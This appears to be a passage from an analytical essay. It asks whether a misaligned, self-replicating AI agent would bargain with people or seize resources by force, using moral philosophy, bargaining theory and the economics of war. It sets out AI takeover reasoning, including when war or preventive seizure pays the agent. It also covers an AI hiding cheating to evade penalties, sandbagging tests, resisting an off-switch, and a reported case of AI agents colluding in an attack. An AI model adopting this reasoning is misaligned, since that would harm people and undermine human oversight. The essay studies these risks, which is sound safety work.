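Punishment also works among people because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. In section III of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they "could never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought common humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no duties of justice, and they could keep property only as long as we let them.

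*Hume on Resentment* adds that these creatures could still obey orders, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status. They would have something like a social relationship with their masters, but would neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them. If premise 4 is true, people are in this position. They might still work for the agent and complain about their treatment. The gentle treatment that Hume hoped for comes from sympathy, which an agent that gives human welfare no weight would lack.

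Hume thought something similar had already happened between groups of people. He wrote that Europeans saw themselves as so superior to Native Americans that they abandoned all restraints of justice, and even of humanity, toward them. But he also thought a weaker group could sometimes divide a stronger one. He believed that men acting together had the physical strength to keep women in something like slavery, but that women could usually win over enough men to break the alliance. People facing several rival AI agents might likewise find an ally among them.

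In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart treats "approximate equality" as one of the facts about human beings that explain why societies need rules against violence and theft. Some people are stronger or cleverer than others, but no one can dominate the rest for long without help, if only because everyone has to sleep. Even the strong therefore benefit from a system of mutual restraint. Hart also thought it important that people are vulnerable to attack. He thought these facts could have been otherwise, and he noted that law works differently between states, which are much less equal than individuals.

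A self-replicating agent is less vulnerable because it has backups, and it never has to sleep because its copies can take turns. A dictator has to persuade soldiers and officials to help, and they can desert or rebel. An agent might be able to fill those positions with copies of itself, if the copies stayed loyal. Even so, an agent with 1,000 chips and no weapons is much weaker than any national government, however many backups it has.

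In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that moral rules are constraints that rational people would accept because everyone does better when everyone follows them. Under this view, a form of *contractarianism*, a rational person has no reason to accept constraints for the sake of someone too weak to offer anything in return.

Gauthier also tried to show that keeping agreements can be rational even when nobody enforces them. He assumed that people can partly see each other's character, so a person disposed to cheat will miss out on good deals. Suppose trading partners judge an agent's character correctly with probability q, and trade only if they think it is honest. With the payoffs from the sale, an honest agent averages 3q + 1(1 − q) and a dishonest one averages 5(1 − q) + 1q, so the honest agent does better if q is above two-thirds.

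If the agent could make 2.5 without trading, q would have to be above five-sixths. If it could make 3, honesty would at best do as well as dishonesty, even if partners always judged correctly. An honest character therefore stops being profitable at the same point as repeated trade. People may also find it hard to judge an AI's character. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone with access to a model can examine the billions of numbers that make it up, but nobody has much idea what they mean.

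A common objection to Gauthier is that justice doesn't rest on mutual advantage at all. A newborn can't retaliate and may never repay what it receives, yet killing it would be a grave injustice. People who will live three centuries from now can do nothing for us, but most of us think it would be unjust to poison their water. If the theory leaves out those who most need protection, that seems a reason to reject it. I find this objection convincing against Gauthier's account of what justice is.

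The objection offers less reassurance about what a misaligned agent would do. It shows that the agent would wrong people by robbing them, but an agent that doesn't care about wronging people would have no reason to stop. The objection is much more reassuring about an agent that does care about justice, because such an agent could respect people's rights long after they had lost the power to defend them. Humans sometimes do this. Many countries protect animals from cruelty, although no animal can enforce the law or offer anything in exchange. But these countries also let people kill huge numbers of animals for food.

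### Eight mechanisms of cooperation

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) draws on biologists' explanations of cooperation among competing creatures to list eight mechanisms that support cooperation among people, and considers whether they would extend to AI. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will act on AI systems much as natural selection acts on animals. He expects companies to copy the systems that perform best, which will tend to be selfish. He reasons that a system with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will usually perform better.

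Hendrycks suggests that many generations of AI could pass within minutes, so selection could act quickly. This seems more plausible for copies that make small edits to themselves than for new models, which can take months to train. For now, developers also decide which systems to copy, and they have reasons to reject ones that rob their customers.

*Direct reciprocity* is the exchange of favours by parties who expect to meet again. Hendrycks thinks it will last only while people have something to offer, and compares people's future position with that of ravens, with whom we rarely cooperate. This comparison, like the one with ants, overlooks people's ability to negotiate. He also accepts that reciprocity can be a habit rather than a calculation. An AI trained on human writing might pick up the habit and keep it for some time after it stopped being useful, though competition would favour systems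 that dropped it.

In *indirect reciprocity*, a party helps others because doing so earns it a good reputation. Hendrycks thinks AI systems might care about their reputations with each other but not with people. But an AI that watched another break a contract with people could reasonably wonder whether its own contract was safe. People might then have some protection even if they couldn't punish anyone, though how much would depend on whether AI systems saw them as fellow traders. A bank will lend to a farmer who slaughters cows, for example, because it doesn't expect him to treat bankers the same way.

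*Kin selection* favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Under the standard rule in biology, a tendency to help can spread if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness between the two, exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the loss. Exact copies of an agent would have a relatedness of 1 and should help each other whenever the benefit exceeds the loss. People's relatedness to the agent would be about zero. Hendrycks remarks that we are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that this has done little to make us treat cows well.

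Selective breeding, like kinship, can make one species care about another. People bred dogs to be loyal to them by choosing which dogs would have puppies. Developers could similarly copy only the AI systems that treat people well. This would work as long as people did the choosing and could tell real loyalty from a convincing imitation. Once an agent chose which copies to make, whether the copies treated people well would depend on that agent's goals.

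*Group selection* occurs when groups of cooperators outcompete other groups. Hendrycks argues that mixed groups of people and AI would lose to AI-only groups unless the people added something valuable. Selection between groups should therefore favour mixed groups until AI is close to physical self-sufficiency, and may favour AI-only groups after that.

A fifth possibility is that *morality and reason* will lead intelligent systems to treat people well. Hendrycks thinks we could rely on this only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them. He doubts we should bet humanity's future on all three being true. A utilitarian AI might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy to be happy. A Kantian AI might refuse to kill or deceive people but take no interest in whether they flourish.

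This possibility weakens premise 1, though he is right that it would be a poor safeguard to depend on. If, for illustration, each of the three conditions had an independent 70% chance of being true, all three would hold about a third of the time. In practice, the conditions may not be independent. An agent could also act partly on moral reasons, as most people do, and that might be enough to deter it from seizure when the gain was small.

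Hendrycks is more hopeful about the last three mechanisms. *Incentives* include the rewards and penalties that developers use in training, but these can encourage the wrong behaviour. Hendrycks gives the example of a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, then began pushing children in and rescuing them. Penalties for cheating can similarly teach an agent to hide it. If an agent gains 10 by cheating and loses 100 if caught, it can make cheating worthwhile by reducing its chance of detection from 50% to below 10%. People could pay other AI agents to report fraud, but they would then have to trust those agents.

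A *conscience*, in Hendrycks's sense, is a set of norms that an agent has made its own. Developers might build something like it into an AI to block harmful plans. But an agent without a conscience has more options and may do better in competition, and an agent that can edit its own code might remove its conscience. Copying could also work in people's favour, because an honest agent can copy its conscience exactly, whereas parents can't reliably pass theirs on. An agent that cares about honesty has a reason to keep its copies honest and check them for changes. If it never lets dishonest variants run, selection can't favour them.

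The last mechanism is *institutions*, which may include coalitions of AI systems as well as human regulators. Hendrycks borrows the concept of a *reverse-dominance hierarchy*, in which cooperators band together to stop others from exploiting them. The coalition has to be stronger than the agent it opposes, and people alone might not be strong enough against an agent with many copies and its own chip factories. Arbel and colleagues think that AI-run companies that profited from trade would help defend the legal order against an agent that turned on it. Those companies would have a direct reason to protect people only while trading with them. Once that trade ended, they might let an agent rob people, unless they expected it to rob them next.

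## How bargaining divides the gains, and whether copies bargain as one

People and an agent can both gain by trading, but they still have to agree on terms. In the repair example, the technician needs $5 an hour to live on and the agent would pay up to $17, so they are bargaining over how to split $12 an hour. The split determines both the technician's income and how much the agent would lose by ending the deal.

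### Splitting the surplus

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out the result of such an argument from what each side wants, how it feels about risk and what it gets if they never agree. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that he assumed two rational bargainers of equal skill. Before then, economists had long thought that the outcome depended on "bargaining ability", which nobody could define precisely.

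Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Suppose, for illustration, that people and an agent can produce 100 units together, and that each side would get 10 without the other. An even split gives each a gain of 40, and 40 × 40 = 1,600. A split of 60 to 40 gives gains of 50 and 30, and their product is only 1,500. Nash proved that no other rule has all of these properties:

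- It wastes nothing.
- It treats two sides in identical positions identically.
- It gives the same result whatever units each side uses to measure its payoffs.
- It gives the same result if someone rules out divisions that it would not have picked anyway.

If both sides value every unit equally, each gets its outside option plus half of what remains:

agent's share = agent's outside option + ½ × (total − both outside options)

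In the table below, the total stays at 100 and people's outside option stays at 10.

| Agent's outside option (illustrative) | Agent's share | People's share | Each side's gain from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 60 | 75 | 25 | 15 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

As the agent's outside option improves, its share rises and its reason to keep the deal weakens. An agent that gets 75 from a deal and could get 60 without it would lose 15 by leaving, while one that gets 50 and could get only 10 elsewhere would lose 40. The terms of trade alone therefore don't show how much an agent has to lose. An agent that keeps winning better terms from people may be getting closer to not needing them.

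The gain also protects the deal against new costs. When the agent's outside option is 60, the two sides gain 30 between them, so the deal can survive a new tax or security measure that costs them 20. People could also give up some of their own 15 to make the agent less likely to leave. When the outside option is 90, there is no gain, so any extra cost ends the deal and people have no share to give up.

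In the table, the partnership's total stays fixed as the agent's outside option improves, but better machines might raise both. If the total rose to 200 and the agent's outside option to 150, the two sides would have 40 to share beyond their outside options. The agent would take 170, or 85% of the total. That is 20 more than its outside option, compared with a gain of 15 when it took 75%. The agent's gain from cooperating shrinks only if its outside option rises by more than the total does.

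Attitudes to risk can also shift the split. An agent that wants to find as many primes as possible may value its hundredth unit of resources as much as its first, but people value the first units most because they need them to stay alive. Suppose neither side gets anything without a deal, and people's benefit grows only with the square root of what they receive. Nash's solution then gives people a third of the total, because they would give up a lot to avoid the risk of getting nothing. An agent with a modest goal, such as keeping one website online, could be in the weaker position.

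### Who can afford to wait

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling itself. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two sides that take turns to make offers. If one side rejects an offer, it makes its own in the next round, and both lose something by waiting. Let a be the agent's discount factor and h people's. Suppose the agent gets a fraction x of the total when it makes the offer, and people get a fraction y when they do. Each side offers the other exactly what it would get by refusing and waiting a round:

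1 − x = hy and 1 − y = ax

Solving these gives

x = (1 − h) / (1 − ah)

If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9 and the agent makes the first offer, it gets about 53% of the gains. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99 and people's is still 0.9, it gets 92%. The two sides agree immediately because each can work out what further haggling would bring.

Binmore and colleagues write that a bargainer always gains by being more patient. When offers follow each other very quickly, making the first offer no longer matters, and the agent's share is people's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With yearly rates of 2% for the agent and 8% for people, the agent gets 80%.

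Backups could therefore improve an agent's terms as well as its honesty. Suppose people discount the future at 5% a year and the agent doesn't mind waiting, but each year it has a 50% chance of being replaced by a new version that would trade with people on the same terms. Delay hurts the agent far more than it hurts people, so the agent gets only about 7% of the gains. If backups cut the chance of replacement to 5%, the agent gets about half. Backups make this difference only because people could trade with the replacement. If losing the agent ended the trade for both sides, the risk would make people hurry too, and the split would stay close to even.

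An agent that could double its machines every year would also be in a hurry to make a deal, since it would lose growth every month it went without one. So it might accept poor terms from the makers of a part it needed.

Small changes to the model can have large effects. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100, and each instead loses a fixed amount for every day without agreement. The agent loses 1 a day and people lose 2. The agent then gets all 100 if it makes the first offer, and 99 if people do. I trust these models on which side an advantage helps, but not on the exact shares.

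### Alternatives that matter only if someone would take them

Nash's solution gives an agent a larger share whenever its outside option improves. Whether it should depends on how the agent gets that outside payoff. Some payoffs are available while talks continue, such as power from the agent's own solar panels during a long dispute over the price of grid electricity. Others require the agent to abandon the talks, for example by moving its servers to another country or going to war.

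In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two versions of the haggling model, one in which the sides want to settle because they are impatient and one in which they want to settle because the talks might break down. When this pressure becomes very small, both versions lead to Nash's solution, but only, they stress, "with the proper disagreement point chosen". Income from the solar panels belongs in that disagreement point. A payoff that the agent can get only by walking out belongs there only if the talks might collapse and leave the agent with it anyway.

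The option to walk out works differently. Suppose both sides are equally patient, so that each would get 50 by haggling. If the agent could get 40 by leaving, people can ignore its threat to go, because leaving would make it worse off. If it could get 60, the threat is credible, and people have to offer 60. They don't have to offer more, because the agent has no better alternative.

| What the agent could get without a deal (illustrative) | Share if this arrives during talks | Share if the agent has to walk out to get it |
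|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 75 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |

This raises people's income but makes the deal less stable. At 60, people keep 40 instead of 25, but the agent gains nothing by staying. If people slightly underestimate what it could get elsewhere, they will offer too little and it will leave. They might be wise to pay it 65, even though they could pay less by bargaining hard.

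Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two predictions on human bargainers. The prediction that an alternative matters only when someone would take it did well against the usual method of adding every alternative to the disagreement point. This result gives some reason to prefer that prediction for deals between people, though an AI agent might bargain differently.

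The result also depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the standard model, a side can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Avner Shaked found that if a side can also leave right after its own offer is refused, several outcomes become possible. In some of them, "this is my final offer" is a believable threat. Shaked had in mind markets where traders close deals quickly by telephone. Software agents that trade in milliseconds seem closer to that case than to two people at a table.

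### Committing to a demand

If the agent could commit to refusing anything below 85, people would do best to accept 15, since they would get only 10 without a deal. But people could make the same kind of commitment first. Bargaining theorists usually assume that neither side can do this, because someone who calls an offer final will often prefer to keep talking if the other side refuses it.

AI agents might make such commitments believable, for instance by letting each other inspect their code. The blog post *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AI systems that each choose a procedure for making demands. Under one such procedure, a system might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. If one system locks in a demand for 50% and the other for 70%, the talks fail and each is left with its outside option. By design,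 the model does not assume that the systems would predict each other well enough to prevent this.

A reader of the post suggested gentler commitments, in which each side destroys part of what the other takes instead of abandoning the deal. Under this rule, if both sides commit to taking 51%, each ends up with 47%, so they waste 6% of the total instead of all of it.

The post is about AI systems bargaining with each other. People can't yet read a model's intentions, so they might not believe an agent that claimed to have made a binding commitment. Another copy of the same agent could judge that claim much better.

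### Gloves

So far, the agent has bargained as a single party, but if it runs as many copies, they might bid against each other. A standard example from the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik shows how much this matters. Two people each own a right-hand glove, and three copies each own a left-hand glove. A pair is worth 10 and a single glove is worth nothing, so the five players can make two pairs, worth 20 in total, with one glove left over.

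The *core* of a game is the set of divisions that no group of players could improve on by leaving and trading among themselves. Shapley and Shubik studied the core of two-sided markets in *The Assignment Game I*. In the glove game, the core contains only one division, in which each person gets 10 and the copies get nothing. The two people and any two copies can make 20 without the third, so they won't accept less than 20 between them, which leaves nothing for the third copy. Any copy could be the third, so none of them gets anything.

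The same thing happens through ordinary price competition. If two copies sell their gloves for 4, the copy without a buyer offers its glove for 3. One of the others then loses its buyer and offers 2, and the price keeps falling.

If the copies bargain as one, nobody undercuts them, so they can hold out for up to the full 20. People can hold out too, so the core includes every price from 0 to 10 a glove.

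| Copies facing two people (illustrative) | What the copies get in total |
|---|---|
| One | 10 |
| Two, competing | Anything from 0 to 20 |
| Three, competing | 0 |
| Three, united | Anything from 0 to 20 |

A single agent does well because two people compete for its glove. If it makes two copies of itself and all three compete with each other, they earn nothing in total. Copying can therefore strengthen people's bargaining position, which is the opposite of its effect on punishment.

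The core exaggerates the effect. Copies need chips and electricity, so they would stop selling once the price fell below their running costs. The *Shapley value*, another way to divide the 20, gives each player the average amount it would add if the players joined in a random order. Three competing copies get 7 in total and three united copies get 10, so unity still helps them, but much less than it does in the core.

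People benefit from this competition only if what they sell is scarcer than what the copies sell. With three people and two copies, people would get nothing in the core, even if the copies competed with each other. The makers of a part that no machine can produce might be on the scarcer side, but most workers would not be, since billions of people can do ordinary work.

### Whether the copies would stay united

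Suppose the three copies agree to charge 8 a glove. They sell two gloves for 16 in total and share the money equally, so each gets 5.33. If one copy secretly offers its glove for 7, the buyer saves 1 and the copy keeps 7. The other two sell one glove for 8 and get 4 each. The copy that cut its price gains 1.67, and the others lose 2.67 between them.

Copies that want the same thing and don't care which of them gets it would never do this, because their total falls from 16 to 15. A copy would do it if it gave the others' losses less than about 63% of the weight it gives its own. The copies can therefore stay united even if each cares somewhat more about itself than about the others.

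Selfish copies might also stay united if they expected to keep trading. Suppose that if any copy breaks their agreement to bargain together, they all go back to competing and get nothing. By the grim-trigger condition, three copies would keep to the agreement if their discount factor were at least (7 − 5.33) / 7 = 0.24, which is very low. The threshold rises as more copies share the same two sales.

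| Selfish copies sharing 16 (illustrative) | Each copy's share | Lowest discount factor that keeps them united |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.33 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.99 |

A few selfish copies could easily fix prices, but hundreds would find it hard, particularly if each could secretly cut its price. The number of copies makes no difference if they share a goal.

Salib and Goldstein don't settle how to count AI systems, but they think the first system to match people across most work could plausibly be a single actor, even if it ran as millions of copies. If the copies had identical goals and could coordinate, treating them as one decision-maker would make the most sense. The first such system might also discourage investment in others, leaving people with no competing system to deal with.

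An earlier essay, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024), gives reasons to think that AI systems could coordinate more easily than people. They might show each other their code, and an exact copy can predict another partly by considering what it would do itself. There may also be only a handful of highly capable systems at first, and small groups agree more easily. But the essay also contains one of the best arguments against assuming that copies would be united.

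### A copy as a competitor

Many accounts of AI risk assume that a capable agent would improve itself, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib argues that an improved system could threaten the original, much as a superhuman AI could threaten people. He imagines a paperclip-making AI that builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI then starts dismantling its creator's hardware.

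Giving the new system the same training might not prevent this. Salib describes an AI that its developers trained to open chests in an environment with more chests than keys. When they moved it to an environment with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to value them. A paperclip AI might likewise learn to value bending metal, while its successor, trained to the same standard, might learn to value casting it. The two would then compete for metal.

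An exact copy avoids the problem of new training because it starts with the original's goal. But Salib points out that the goal may refer to the agent itself. If the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", a copy is a rival. He expects such goals to be the default, because training usually has to reward a system for what that system itself does. A system that got a reward whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little.

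The prime-number agent's copies are allies if its goal is for mathematicians to know more primes, but they compete for chips if its goal is to be the one that finds them. We may not be able to tell from training alone which goal it has, because "more primes" and "more primes found by me" earn the same rewards while a system trains on its own work. Salib's own examples show that systems can learn a goal that was only correlated with the reward. His argument makes rivalry between copies a serious possibility, but I don't think it shows that rivalry is the default.

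METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from each other joined a collective attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. This shows that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone telling them to. But the agents were all looking for the same way to cheat, so the attack is weak evidence of whether copies would stay united when one could gain at another's expense.

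Salib thinks an agent's willingness to improve itself depends on the order in which it learns three things: to see the danger, to build a better system, and to make that system share its goals. He expects them to come in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A cautious agent would then stop improving itself at roughly human ability until it could trust its successor. But once it could pass on its goals reliably, it could make copies and successors that bargained as one.

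### Keeping control of a copy

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. In the model, a stronger party can take everything from a weaker one. A paperclip AI begins with no strength. If it could build up strength by itself, and the resources it gained were always worth more than the effort, it would eventually take everything.

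But Gans assumes that an AI can improve only by creating specialist AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in power. If a paperclip AI switched on such a specialist, the specialist would use everything it could get to gain more power. It would be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it would take that AI's resources too, and the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore never switches it on. It is willing to create research specialists, because they have no power and it can withhold resources from them. The paperclip AI stays weak and has to trade for what it wants, so its existence doesn't leave people worse off.

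The paperclip AI could try giving the specialist the goal of gathering resources and handing them over, but Gans argues that the specialist could never be certain it had finished. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it might keep gathering power in case its creator needed more, and use resources its creator wanted for paperclips.

Gans accepts that the result fails if a single AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals. Salib thinks the assumption about specialists is contestable, as is the assumption that an AI can't solve the alignment problem. In the model, an agent also has no reason to avoid exact copies that share its goal, because the danger comes from specialists with different goals.

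It does suggest that an agent should be careful about what it lets its copies control. If one copy ran the robots guarding the chip factory and that copy's goals drifted, it could keep the factory for itself. The agent might have to limit each copy's power and use chip time to check that the copy's goals hadn't changed.

These checks could make people more attractive to hire. If checking the copy that would otherwise do the repair takes a tenth of a chip-hour, worth $4, the most the agent would pay the technician rises from $17 to $21. This assumes the $3 transaction cost already covers checking the technician, who might also have reasons to betray the agent.

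Whether the copies cooperate would also affect what they could do without people. No single copy could run the whole chip supply chain, so if the copies couldn't cooperate, each would still depend on human suppliers, even if the group had all the necessary skills. Copies with different goals could still trade with each other if they could enforce their contracts, as competing human companies do when they buy each other's parts. Competition between copies might then get people a better price for whatever the copies still needed from them, without making the copies depend on them for longer.

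## When seizing is worth more than bargaining

An agent bargaining over gloves can refuse to sell its own but can't make people hand over theirs, though an agent that controlled weapons or a power grid could try. Premise 5 is that the agent loses less by seizing what it wants than by buying it or going without. If people can fight back, seizure risks a war, which would destroy some of what both sides want. The agent therefore has to compare war with the best deal people would accept to avoid one, which may be much better for the agent than the deal they offer now.

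This comparison matters for what Salib and Goldstein call moderate-power systems, which have some chance of escaping or ending human control but could also lose. An agent that people could not resist at all would not need to bargain to avoid a war.

### Why some deal should beat war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders fight when both sides know in advance that war will bring losses. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. If they go to war instead, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

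Goldstein applies this model to people and AI. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. An equal peaceful division would give each 50%. Both sides therefore gain from peace even if they never trade, because they keep the 20% that fighting would have destroyed.

Let p be the agent's chance of winning and d the fraction that war destroys. War is worth p(1 − d) to the agent and (1 − p)(1 − d) to people. The *bargaining range* is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, which means that

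p(1 − d) < agent's share < p(1 − d) + d

Goldstein's paper gives the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what people would get from war, and they would make any concession that left them with more. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses the same set-up and shows that the side making a concession always does better than it would by fighting, because it keeps what the war would have destroyed.

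| Agent's chance of winning (illustrative, war destroys 20%) | Agent's share in a peaceful deal | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8–28% | 72–92% |
| 50% | 40–60% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 72–92% | 8–28% |

The range is always 20 points wide, but it moves against people as the agent gets stronger, so peace with a very strong agent could leave them with little.

The current division may also lie outside the range. An agent that owns only 5% of the resources but has an even chance of winning would do better by fighting, since war is worth 40% to it. Premise 5 would be true if people refused to give up anything and false if they offered half. Under current law AI systems own nothing, so even an agent with a 10% chance of winning might prefer war if losing would leave it no worse off.

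Fearon considers whether some disputes, such as which of two princes should take a throne, have no middle ground. He doubts that this causes many wars, because one side can usually pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Chips and electricity would be much easier for people and an agent to divide than a throne.

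### Disagreeing about who would win

A bargaining range may disappear if the two sides disagree about their chances of winning a war. Suppose the agent thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, people think they have a 60% chance, and war would destroy 20% of the resources. The agent then wants at least 56% of the resources and people want at least 48%, which adds up to more than 100%. At that level of destruction, the range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 125%.

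Goldstein thinks people and AI are unusually likely to disagree about their chances of winning a war. His first reason is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. Developers often test models with multiple-choice questions, but nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. The two sides have never fought before, and they might fight over data and networks, where there is little experience to learn from. Weapons that kill people may also do nothing to computers.

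His second reason is that AI systems are opaque. Their plans come from training, and their designers don't write them down. A system may also behave predictably in tests but surprisingly in a new setting, or act too fast for people to follow.

But two sides can find an outcome hard to predict and still agree on the odds. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. Goldstein accepts that difficulty alone is not enough, but adds that AI systems may analyse evidence differently and that people may be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. If people were certain of winning, they would demand at least 80%, and an agent would accept the rest only if it put its own chances at 25% or less.

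Each side may also have secrets and a reason to bluff. Before their war with Russia in 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their forces were better than the Russians believed. Fearon explains that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them so, and that revealing the war plan could have made it fail. An agent that had found a flaw that let it shut down a power grid would have the same difficulty, because proving that the flaw existed would let people repair it.

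*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal research, explains how much it matters whether both sides know the balance of power. If they do, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to military strength, and both will prefer this to fighting. An agent with a 60% chance of winning would get 60%, compared with 48% from war. If military strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, because a strong side won't settle for a small share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong unless pretending carries some risk of war.

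Developers can run a model through thousands of tests before releasing it, which no government can do with a rival's army. Goldstein's comparison with human enemies leaves out this advantage. The tests would be less useful if the agent performed badly on purpose. Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, research into how models reason, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence more like people do.

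Better information would not prevent every war, however. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, because it was not prepared to give him that much. Two sides can also agree exactly on their chances of winning and still fight if they expect those chances to change.

### When power is about to shift

As an illustration, suppose people are strong this year but expect to be weaker next year, because the agent is copying itself and building more machines. The resources are worth 1 in each year. War destroys 20% of them, and whoever wins a war this year keeps the rest in both years. If people would win now with probability 0.9, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them.

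If people wait, the most they can get this year is all of the resources, worth 1. If their odds then fall to 0.4, a war next year would be worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to them, and the agent would have no reason to concede more than that. Waiting would therefore bring people at most 1.32, which is less than attacking now is worth, so they attack. They would wait if their odds next year were above 0.55. At 0.6, for example, waiting would bring them up to 1.48.

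The war leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. People expect 1.44 from the war and the agent expects 0.16. If the agent could promise people everything this year and 0.5 next year, people would get 1.5 and the agent 0.5. But next year the agent could offer them 0.32 instead, and they would have to take it. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal both sides want now fails because one of them will later have reason to break it. Fearon adds that the weakening side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't fear an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept.

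The figure of 1.32 is correct only if the agent keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting next year, as in Fearon's model, where the rising side sets the terms. In Powell's version, the declining side, here people, makes the offers. People would then offer the agent only its own value for war, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and keep 0.52. Waiting would be worth 1.52, so they would not attack. If the two sides split the savings equally, as in Nash's solution, waiting would be worth 1.42 and people would narrowly prefer to attack.

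| Who keeps the savings from peace (illustrative) | Value of waiting if people's odds fall to 0.4 | People attack if their odds will fall below… | The same, with a long future |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1.32 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Half each | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| People | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The last column assumes that the new odds are permanent and that people value later years almost as much as this one, so one good year counts for very little against all the worse ones. If the agent keeps all the savings, any fall in people's odds makes them attack.

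Powell gives a more general condition. Leaving discounting aside, bargaining fails if

rise in the agent's value for war > total resources − both sides' value for war now

The right-hand side is what they would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the agent's value for war rises from 0.16 to 0.48, an increase of 0.32. Peace saves 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, which is more than that increase, so peace can last under Powell's assumption about offers. If people's odds fell to 0.2, the agent's value for war would rise by 0.48, which is more than peace saves, and people would attack.

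Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war. Suppose people's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.9 to 0.4, and they value each year's resources at 0.9 times the previous year's. On Powell's assumption, fighting now is worth 7.2 to them. If the whole shift comes next year, waiting is worth only 5.7, so they attack. If it comes in ten equal yearly steps, waiting is worth 8.3, so they keep the peace. But if people are more patient and value each year at 0.95 times the one before, attacking is worth slightly more than waiting even in the slow case, 14.4 against 14.3. Slow growth therefore makes peace easier, but patience makes a preventive attack more tempting, even though it helped to keep both sides honest in trade.

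### How fast an agent's power might grow

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift. First, models become predictably more accurate as developers use more data and computing power, a pattern described by *scaling laws*. Second, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. Third, AI systems may help to build better AI systems, so that each improvement speeds up the next. He thinks sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or make a deal.

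Scaling laws measure how well a model predicts data, not its chance of winning a war. Replication may be a more direct reason for concern, especially if an agent's robot factories could double their output every year, as Davidson and Hadshar think possible. Copying its software would add to its power only as fast as it could get chips to run the copies.

States have acted on this reasoning. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, however, thinks that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing army made them more willing to risk war in 1914 but didn't cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

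*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Goldstein's arguments should likewise make us expect a higher risk of war, but we can't work out from them how high.

### Giving up power to keep the peace

A rising agent has a reason to limit its growth. In the two-year example, it expects only 0.16 if people attack. If it gave up enough machines that people's odds of winning fell only to 0.6, not 0.4, people would accept everything this year and 0.48 next year. That would leave the agent with 0.52, more than three times what it expects from war. Fearon notes that states in classical European diplomacy sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for the same reason.

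A self-replicating agent would struggle to make this kind of concession believable. People would have to check that it was not running copies on hidden chips and could not quickly rebuild what it had given up. A government may need years to replace a scrapped fleet of warships, but an agent could restore deleted copies in minutes, so it would have to give up chips and factories.

Goldstein suggests that people should cap increases in AI capabilities and prevent AI systems from improving themselves. But he thinks compromise on such issues is unusually difficult, because the agreement itself changes who would win a war. If people allow an agent to improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger. If the agent accepts an off-switch, it becomes much weaker, and people can then demand more.

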